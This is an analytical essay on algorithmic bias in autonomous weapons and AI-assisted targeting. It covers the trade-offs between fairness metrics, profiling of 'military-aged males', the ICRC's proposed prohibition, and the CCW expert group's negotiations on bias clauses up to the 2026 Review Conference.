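At the Vienna conference, Anja Kaspersen of the engineers' association IEEE said that 90% accuracy may be acceptable elsewhere, but that in combat the other 10% means many lives lost. This is a good reason to demand very low error rates, but it is a reason to prefer soldiers to machines only if soldiers make fewer mistakes.

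### Which errors should be equal?

A defender of the technology can accept all the evidence of bias and conclude that engineers should fix it. Pulse oximeters overestimate blood oxygen more often in patients with dark skin, and US regulators responded by proposing better testing rather than a ban. By the same reasoning, no force should field a weapon system until it has passed tests in each group it will be used among.

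Acheson doubts that the people in charge want to fix algorithmic bias. The submission cites a 2025 WIRED report that NIST had dropped "AI fairness" and "AI safety" from the skills it expected of researchers working with the US AI Safety Institute. That change concerned civilian research and is weak evidence of how armed forces test weapons, but fixing bias does depend on someone being willing to fund the work.

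Judging whether a system is unbiased also requires a standard, because "unbiased" can mean several things. Suppose, hypothetically, that two populations have a million people each, and that fighters make up 10% of the first and 1% of the second. In both, a system identifies 90% of the fighters, and 90% of the people it flags are fighters.

| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 100,000 | 10,000 |
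| Civilians | 900,000 | 990,000 |
| Fighters marked | 90,000 | 9,000 |
| Civilians wrongly marked | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Precision | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 1.1% | 0.1% |

Civilians in the first population are eleven times as likely as civilians in the second to be wrongly marked. But an officer reading the two lists would see equal treatment, because nine names in ten are correct on both.

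Developers could equalise civilians' risk of being wrongly marked, but the system's precision, meaning the share of people it marks who are fighters, would then differ between the two populations. If the system still found 90% of fighters and wrongly marked 1.1% of civilians in both places, its list for the second population would hold 9,000 fighters and 11,000 civilians, a precision of 45%. Lowering the first population's rate to 0.1% instead, while still finding 90% of its fighters, would require a precision of 99% there.

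The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved the general result in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). She was writing about COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had rated Black people as higher risk almost twice as often as white people. The company behind COMPAS answered that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova showed how both statements could be true, using an identity that links the error rates:

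False positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × share of fighters found

Here p is the proportion of the population who are fighters (in her case, who reoffend). The formula gives 1/9 × 1/9 × 0.9, or 1.1%, for the first population and 1/99 × 1/9 × 0.9, or 0.1%, for the second. If p differs between two groups, an imperfect system that finds some fighters cannot have the same precision, detection rate and false positive rate in both.

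A supplier who promises an unbiased targeting system therefore has to say which measure is equal across populations. An officer deciding about one person needs to know how likely that person is to be a fighter, so precision matters most for the legal rule on doubt. Someone asking whether a war endangers one people's civilians more than another's needs the false positive rate. Chouldechova's result does not determine which comparison matters more morally. It also does not excuse avoidable errors, because a better system can lower the risk to civilians in both populations.

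In war, nobody has a reliable count of fighters, and the attacking force often supplies the estimate. Courts face a milder form of this problem. A loose definition of "fighter", which could have inflated Lavender's reported precision, would also inflate p.

### Men of military age

Some profiles are objectionable even when the software works as designed. Acheson points out that a force could deliberately program a system to target people with certain "markers" or identities, and a test would find no malfunction. Acheson's most developed example is the "military-aged male".

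Attackers who use this category treat sex and age as a proxy for being a militant when they choose a target, when they permit a strike because only men are present, and when they count the dead afterwards. They may do so without any hostility towards men. Acheson calls this practice gender-based violence because it makes a man's sex a reason to treat his death as acceptable. Sex and age are also poor evidence that someone is a militant. If one in ten men of military age in a district is a fighter, a profile based only on sex and age will misidentify nine in ten of the men it marks.

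Acheson argues that the practice also harms women, because treating men as natural fighters implies that women are weak and need protection, which helps to exclude them from political authority. This is an interpretation of how gender norms work, and it would be hard to separate the effect of targeting practice from war's other effects on a society.

Acheson cites American "signature strikes" as a precedent. These were drone attacks on people whose behaviour fitted a pattern, although the attackers did not know who they were. According to documents leaked to *The Intercept* in 2015, analysts drew on video feeds, email, social media, spy planes and mobile phones, and used algorithms to search the material for patterns. Acheson attributes thousands of civilian casualties to signature strikes, but the figure is hard to check because the summary of drone casualties that the US government published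 in 2016 did not count them separately. The practice shows that profiling people for attack came before autonomous weapons. Acheson fears that developers will write the assumptions behind those strikes into code, where they will persist with little or no human review.

The submission calls its approach intersectional because it considers how sex, race, class, disability and other characteristics combine. This matters for testing because a system may have tolerable error rates for men as a whole and for an ethnic minority as a whole, but a very high error rate for young men in that minority. Stop Killer Robots uses predictive policing to show how location adds to the problem. Crime statistics lead police to poor neighbourhoods, which they then police more heavily. Drones that watch the same valleys every day could produce a similar pattern.

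An intelligence officer could fairly defend using sex to narrow a search. When fighters wear no uniform, analysts have to rely on some sign, and sex is informative if an armed group admits only men. Removing it from the model could add women to the list without necessarily saving any men. But this defence does not justify treating sex and age as sufficient for an attack, which is the practice Acheson describes.

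Neil Renic of the Centre for Military Studies, another speaker in Vienna, feared that autonomous weapons would encourage that slide, because systematic killing favours fixed and overly broad categories. He worried in particular about someone hard-coding "military-age male" into a weapon. Yet he found it less problematic for a weapon to select uniformed enemies on the deck of a ship, far from civilians. His objection depends heavily on the category and the setting. Acheson goes much further and calls for a ban on all military use of AI, which would include supply software that does not profile people.

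### Does the method of selection wrong the victim?

Renic's sailors are a difficulty for anyone who thinks profiling is wrong in itself. The law of war already permits killing people because they belong to a group. An army cook asleep in his barracks may have been conscripted and may never have fired a shot, but he is a lawful target because he is a member of the armed forces. Nobody has to prove him guilty of anything. Acheson, who opposes all war, can accept that killing him is wrong too. A critic who accepts the ordinary law of war needs to explain how killing the cook differs from killing someone because he fits a data profile.

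A uniform, unlike a profile, is a public sign. An army cook knows that his uniform makes him a target, and he can end his exposure by surrendering. A man whose phone records happen to resemble a militant's doesn't know about the resemblance and has no way to end it. This is a strong objection to ratings like those that intelligence officers said Lavender produced. It is much weaker against a weapon that attacks only uniformed soldiers and reliably spares those who surrender.

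Against such a weapon, critics would have to rely mainly on the argument from dignity. In its 2021 position, the ICRC connects the losses of human agency, moral responsibility and dignity in what it calls "death by algorithm". It argues that unless a person has effectively deliberated about a killing, nobody has made a morally responsible decision or recognised the victim's dignity.

Several philosophers and computer scientists doubt that the way a target is selected wrongs the victim. Dieter Birnbacher has questioned whether being killed by an autonomous weapon violates dignity more than being killed by a conventional one, and Amanda Sharkey argued in 2019 that opponents of these weapons should not rest their case on dignity alone. A soldier killed by an artillery shell fired at a map reference had no chance to plead with the gunners, who never saw him or thought about him as an individual.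 If his death did not violate his dignity, it is hard to see why being killed because of a sensor match would.

A defender of the dignity argument can answer that the wrong lies in the lack of a human decision about each strike, whatever the victim experiences. An artillery officer chooses to shell a position at a certain hour and can be asked why. The user of an autonomous weapon does not choose, or even know, the particular target or the exact time of the strike. But this is a difference of degree. A commander who activates a weapon over one enemy trench for ten minutes has decided nearly as much as the artillery officer. The dignity argument is much more convincing when a commander releases the weapon over a valley for a week, because that commander has decided very little about who will die.

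If deliberation is what matters, the objection also applies to some strikes that a human approves. An officer who spends 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike has hardly deliberated. Stop Killer Robots accepts this implication, arguing in its UN submission that strikes with only nominal human approval are close to autonomous ones, and that many of the rules for autonomous weapons will need to be extended to decision-support software.

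### The ICRC's case for a ban

The ICRC had called for international limits on autonomous weapons since 2015 without saying whether they should be legally binding. In May 2021 it recommended new binding rules that would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, prohibit those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and restrict the rest. It justified the ban on targeting people by citing ethics and the need to protect civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers.

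A profile can be right about who someone is and still wrong about whether the law allows an attack on them. The ICRC's 2026 paper gives the example of a civilian stealing weapons from a military base. He keeps his protection from attack if he plans to sell them for his own profit, but if he is stealing them to help the enemy, he loses it for as long as he takes part in the hostilities. A sensor would record the same movements in both cases. A soldier putting down a rifle may also look to a sensor much like one about to raise it. Even states disagree about what a white flag means. Belgium, Cameroon and France are among the states that treat it as a sign of surrender, while Canada, Côte d'Ivoire and the United States treat it as a request to talk.

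Human soldiers face the same ambiguities. A sniper 500 metres away cannot see the thief's motive either, and engineers could program a weapon to hold fire whenever a reading is unclear. The main difference is timing. A soldier judges the situation when firing, while the commander of an autonomous weapon must anticipate, before activating it, every person who might trigger it, and someone can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds. The ICRC is right to limit its conclusion to foreseeable wars and machines. It finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using these weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of violations, but this does not prove that no such weapon could ever comply.

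The ICRC also cites the treaty ban on anti-personnel landmines, which it regards as crude autonomous weapons. But it attributes that ban to the mines' indiscriminate effects. The precedent therefore supports a prohibition based on predictable errors better than one based on dignity.

The ICRC now relies more on such practical grounds. The 2026 paper, first published in October 2025, sets ethics aside and reaches the same prohibition through IHL. The ICRC's August *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) adds that police, who work under stricter rules on force, might adopt the weapons, and that armed groups or criminals might acquire them. Both dangers would remain even if the weapons were accurate.

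The ethical claim is still being made, however. On 25 August 2026, the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, issued a joint appeal that called the autonomous targeting of humans a "moral red line" (Al-Monitor, 2026). JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that they again asked for a treaty prohibiting unpredictable autonomous weapons and anti-personnel ones.

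The ICRC was still pressing for limits in November 2026. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November, it urged states to act immediately to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. Six days later, in *ICRC president*, a statement to the UN Security Council, Spoljaric (2026) called for human control over every weapon, technology and method of war.

The ICRC's proposed wording in the August paper would prohibit, in all circumstances, developing or using an autonomous weapon that is triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The clause includes no test of accuracy or bias, so it would prohibit even an anti-personnel weapon with a perfect record. It would not cover an anti-tank weapon that kept mistaking one region's farm lorries for armoured vehicles, which the ICRC would leave to its other proposed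 rules.

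## How have states and armed forces responded?

The ICRC sent its proposed ban to a group of governments that had already argued for seven years over a few words about bias. Meanwhile, some armed forces had adopted their own principles, which treat bias as a technical fault for developers to reduce.

### The wording on bias, 2019 to 2023

According to Thompson Chengeta, a draft of the GGE's 2019 report included a paragraph warning that autonomous weapons could worsen racial and gender discrimination. No state objected to the paragraph during the debate, he writes, but it was missing from the version delegates received that evening. South Africa and Canada asked why, but it was not restored. The chair's report for that year said only that possible bias in data sets needed further clarification.

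In 2021 Argentina, Costa Rica, Ecuador, El Salvador, Palestine, Panama, Peru, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Uruguay submitted a joint paper stating that "weapon systems are not neutral". They argued that data sets can amplify gender and racial bias and so affect compliance with international law. Seven of the ten and Nigeria proposed a new protocol to the CCW that would have required its parties to ensure that weapons "do not rely on datasets that can perpetuate or amplify social biases". Read literally, this requirement would rule out almost any weapon trained on data about people, because almost all such data can reproduce some bias.

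States discussed the wording again on 17 May 2023, when a draft report mentioned automation bias and "unintended bias" in passing. The Philippines asked for a clearer reference to racial and gender bias. Canada wanted the text to mention ethnicity, gender, age and disability. Costa Rica, Panama and Mexico supported them, and Mexico asked for measures to prevent bias, not just mitigate it. The final report encouraged measures to reduce automation bias in operators and unintended bias in AI capabilities, but it included none of the changes these states had requested.

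The word "unintended" matters because some biased targeting is deliberate. If a force programs a weapon to attack men of military age, the weapon's bias against civilian men is part of the design, so a clause on unintended bias arguably does not cover it. Palestine had raised this problem two months earlier, arguing that selecting people by encoded data would "likely entrench bias and discrimination through flawed profiling".

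Heavily armed states mostly left algorithmic bias out of their submissions to the CCW. Among the 73 papers and proposals submitted between 2017 and 2023, those from the United States, Russia, Britain and Australia dealt with accidental attacks, civilian casualties, loss of control and terrorists acquiring the weapons. Almost none mentioned racial, ethnic or gender bias. The omission neither rebuts concerns about bias nor shows that these governments think it is harmless.

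Many of the countries with most reason to worry were absent from the talks on autonomous weapons held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In 2023, 65 UN members were outside the CCW, and fewer than half of African states had joined or signed it. Only two African delegations, Algeria and South Africa, spoke at that May's session, both briefly. Caribbean governments, most of them outside the treaty, met separately in September 2023 and declared that autonomous weapons should not deepen discrimination on grounds such as race, nationality, class, religion, gender or age.

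In December 2023 the UN General Assembly, where all these countries have a vote, adopted resolution 78/241 by 152 votes to 4. It asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on the humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical problems of autonomous weapons. That list does not include bias or human rights, though a government could raise bias under almost any of them.

### What the expert group agreed in 2026

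From 2024 the GGE's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a draft known as the rolling text, which he revised between sessions. The September 2024 version mentioned bias in data sets and automation bias. In *The issue of bias*, a paper for the youth organisation Encode Justice, Colijn and Podar (2024) objected that these are not the only kinds of bias. They were right, because a camera that underexposes dark skin or a badly chosen threshold can produce unequal errors even when the training data are representative.

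In a later version, states were asked to "detect, correct or mitigate" bias. In December 2025 the chair changed this to "prevent and mitigate". According to Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, he also removed a reference to AI models so that the clause would not be limited to them. Under the resulting clause, in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states "should" take measures against unintended bias "as much as possible".

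Mexico got part of what it had asked for in 2023. The new wording is stronger in one way, because the old "or" would have let a state settle for mitigation alone. But the clause no longer mentions detection, and developers can't mitigate a disparity that nobody has measured. Acheson reports that some observers at the chair's January consultation also wanted the clause to connect bias with the rule of distinction.

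In *Box IV* (2026), a March statement to the GGE, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots proposed replacing "unintended bias" with "algorithmic bias", which would remove the question of intent. It also asked states to turn the recommendations into legal duties and to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

The clauses on bias were still in the draft on 3 September, the day before the group adopted its report. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of that morning's meeting, records Armenia welcoming the "safeguards concerning reliability and bias". Peru supported the provisions on "unintentional bias" and automation bias that afternoon, according to the United Nations transcript of the session. Neither country asked for the text to mention race or gender.

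The report of 4 September (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) contains the group's first agreed set of elements for a possible instrument. Paragraph 25, quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons and technological components that together can identify, choose and attack a target with fatal results while no human operator intervenes.

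According to the United Nations transcript, the chair put two interpretations on record before the adoption. The first was that a system counts because of what it can do, whatever its designers intended. The second was that a system counts if people give it a category of targets and it chooses within that category. He distinguished such a category from a group that the attackers have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. Under the second interpretation, a weapon released to look for men carrying rifles would count.

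Lavender, as Israeli officers described it, would not count as an autonomous weapon, because an officer approved each strike. But Aurel Sari points out in the EJIL: Talk! analysis that the words "operating together" could cover a loose network in which analysis software passes targets to a weapon. A program like Lavender might then count if it sent its results straight to armed drones.

### What came out of the text, and what happens next

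The draft lost several safeguards in its last days. In August the ICRC had urged states to keep four paragraphs of prohibitions. On 3 September the chair deleted the one under which states would refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that could not be used lawfully. He said that some delegations, which he did not name, would not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, and that "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Austria, Brazil, Belgium, Germany and Chile were among those that regretted the deletion.

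Chile and Stop Killer Robots also objected to the removal of "explainable" from a list of qualities that the systems should have. The removal matters for bias because reviewers who can see why a system flagged a person are more likely to notice when it uses dress or neighbourhood as a substitute for ethnicity.

The United States and Russia objected to another safeguard, a review of weapons after they have been modified. According to the United Nations transcript, the United States said it "cannot accept" the clause, and Russia called it redundant and asked for its deletion. Britain objected more narrowly to the drafting, saying reviewers should ask whether a modified weapon can still be used lawfully, not whether the modification itself complies with the law. The chair set the clause aside for further talks.

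Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the final report did not fully reflect the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The decision on whether to negotiate was up to the CCW's Review Conference, which met in Geneva that November. Stop Killer Robots reported in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* that 98 states supported such an instrument by the conference's midpoint.

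In the early hours of 21 November, the conference agreed to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). It did not give a mandate to negotiate a legally binding treaty. The agreed verb was "elaborate", according to Mills (2026), in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*. The conference left it to the expert group to recommend whether the text should be binding, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026) reports.

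Mills lists Russia, the United States and Israel as opponents of a binding treaty. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP story, also describes the United States and Russia as reluctant, but Mills's claim about Israel has less support. The mandate leaves nearly every question about bias undecided, and by 2028 states could make the clause a duty, keep it as advice or drop it.

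### The case against new rules

In December 2021, several states objected that human rights law does not belong in a forum on IHL. This is a poor argument for leaving out bias, because the ten states had based their case on compliance with international law, and a weapon that cannot recognise one region's civilians raises a problem under the IHL rule of distinction. The group also agreed by consensus to include unintended bias in its 2023 report, a CCW document, which makes the objection hard to extend to bias. The objection is stronger against a clause that would forbid unequal risk as a wrong in itself, even where an armed force had followed every IHL rule on attacks.

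Russia argues more broadly that existing law is enough. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said that IHL fully applies to weapons using AI and that it saw no "convincing arguments" for additional restrictions or prohibitions. It also said that the weapons could reduce the harm done in war, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. It did not mention bias in that statement.

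The United States has resisted detailed international standards since the talks began. In 2017 it argued that prohibitions should address "intentional wrongdoing" and that "mere accidents or equipment malfunctions" do not violate the law of war. A year later it opposed any attempt to "codify best practices or set new international standards" for how people and machines interact and preferred voluntary measures.

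The American point about accidents is fair when nobody could have foreseen the malfunction. It is much weaker if an ordinary test would have revealed the bias, and weaker still if a test has already revealed it.

In March 2026 the American delegation also refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to Varella's *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (2026). An officer could trust a biased system in good faith, so the American wording would have required someone to look for the bias only if "care" included doing so.

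Turkey accepted the September report only on the understanding that it created no new legal obligations, and opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument. Because the report needed consensus, the states that wanted the fewest commitments had great influence over its wording.

### The armed forces' own principles

The phrase "unintended bias" appeared in American military policy before it appeared in the CCW's 2023 report. In February 2020 the US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI. Under the "equitable" principle, it promised "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias in AI capabilities". NATO's 2021 AI strategy made a similar commitment covering both applications and data sets. Britain's 2022 policy requires those responsible for a system to reduce the risk of biased or harmful results when it enters service and as it learns, changes or is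 put to new uses. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and dozens of states have endorsed, also calls for steps to minimise unintended bias.

These commitments show that several governments accept bias as a military problem, and they give engineers and reviewers grounds for demanding better data. But they are not binding international law, and they do not set a maximum gap in error rates between groups. Like the CCW wording, they treat bias as an unintended engineering flaw and do not address the objection that people should not be targeted by profile at all.

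American policy on autonomous weapons is more specific. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 applies the 2020 principles to AI in such weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the systems must be robust enough to minimise failures that could lead to unintended engagements. A system must be tested again if its operating state changes, for example through machine learning. The United States has therefore imposed on itself something close to the safeguard it rejected in Geneva, though retesting a weapon is not a legal review.

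It is unclear how long those requirements will last. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that declared diversity, equity and inclusion had no place in the department and rejected models with ideological "tuning". Those statements do not forbid testing a target classifier on different populations, but they could make officers reluctant to ask for error rates by sex or ethnicity. The Pentagon also ordered a revision of Directive 3000.09 in 2026.

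The revision could also affect commercial contracts. Varella quotes the reported terms of OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, which bar the company's system from independently directing autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If the department relaxed its policy, that part of the restriction would also weaken.

### Would testing catch the problem?

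Testing is the best answer governments have to the complaint that autonomous weapons make more errors with some groups of people than others, because an armed force can fix the problems it finds before anyone is hurt. But tests can reveal these differences only if they include the groups affected.

The December 2025 GGE on LAWS text calls for testing that includes "realistic simulations" of operational environments, but does not specify which people the simulations should represent. In the earlier invented example from Gaza, protected people in the smaller group were about 66 times as likely as those in the larger group to be wrongly marked. A random test of 1,000 protected people would include about 22 from the smaller group and, on average, wrongly mark one of them and fewer than one of the other 978. The testers would see one or two mistakes and have no reason to suspect a disparity.

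Testers would need to sample each group separately. To be 95% confident that a system wrongly marks fewer than one civilian in 1,000, they must run it on about 3,000 civilians without error. Reaching the same confidence for men and women in three age bands and four regions, or 24 groups, would require about 72,000 cases. Simulation can supply that many cases, but simulated civilians behave as the programmers expect civilians to behave. Stop Killer Robots warned the GGE that simulations give only an indication of how simple, deterministic weapons will behave and are unreliable for more complex ones.

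The texts also don't specify how many errors are acceptable. The September draft referred to systems working in an "adequately reliable manner", and a speaker from Nottingham University told the meeting that this standard was unclear. Setting a single maximum error rate would not be enough, because the harm depends on how many people the weapon encounters. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a weapon would wrongly mark 50 civilians as targets in a town of 50,000, and probably none on an empty stretch of sea.

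Outsiders may never see the results, since the December text encourages states to exchange practices on legal review only voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. Turkey, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, objected to copying the wording of Article 36 into the clause on reviews. It also stated for the record that the final report should not require states to share source code or training data. Secrecy has a legitimate military purpose, since an enemy who knows which cases fool a weapon can imitate them. But a force could publish how it tests and which populations it includes without revealing those cases.

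Even a good test measures a weapon's performance only on the people and in the conditions it includes. The December clause on reviewing changes applies when someone develops or modifies a weapon. But moving an unmodified weapon from a desert to a farming valley may change its error rate for civilians, even though the software stays the same. At the September meeting, Brazil suggested covering such cases by having the clause on modified weapons refer to substantial changes in the circumstances in which a weapon can lawfully be used.
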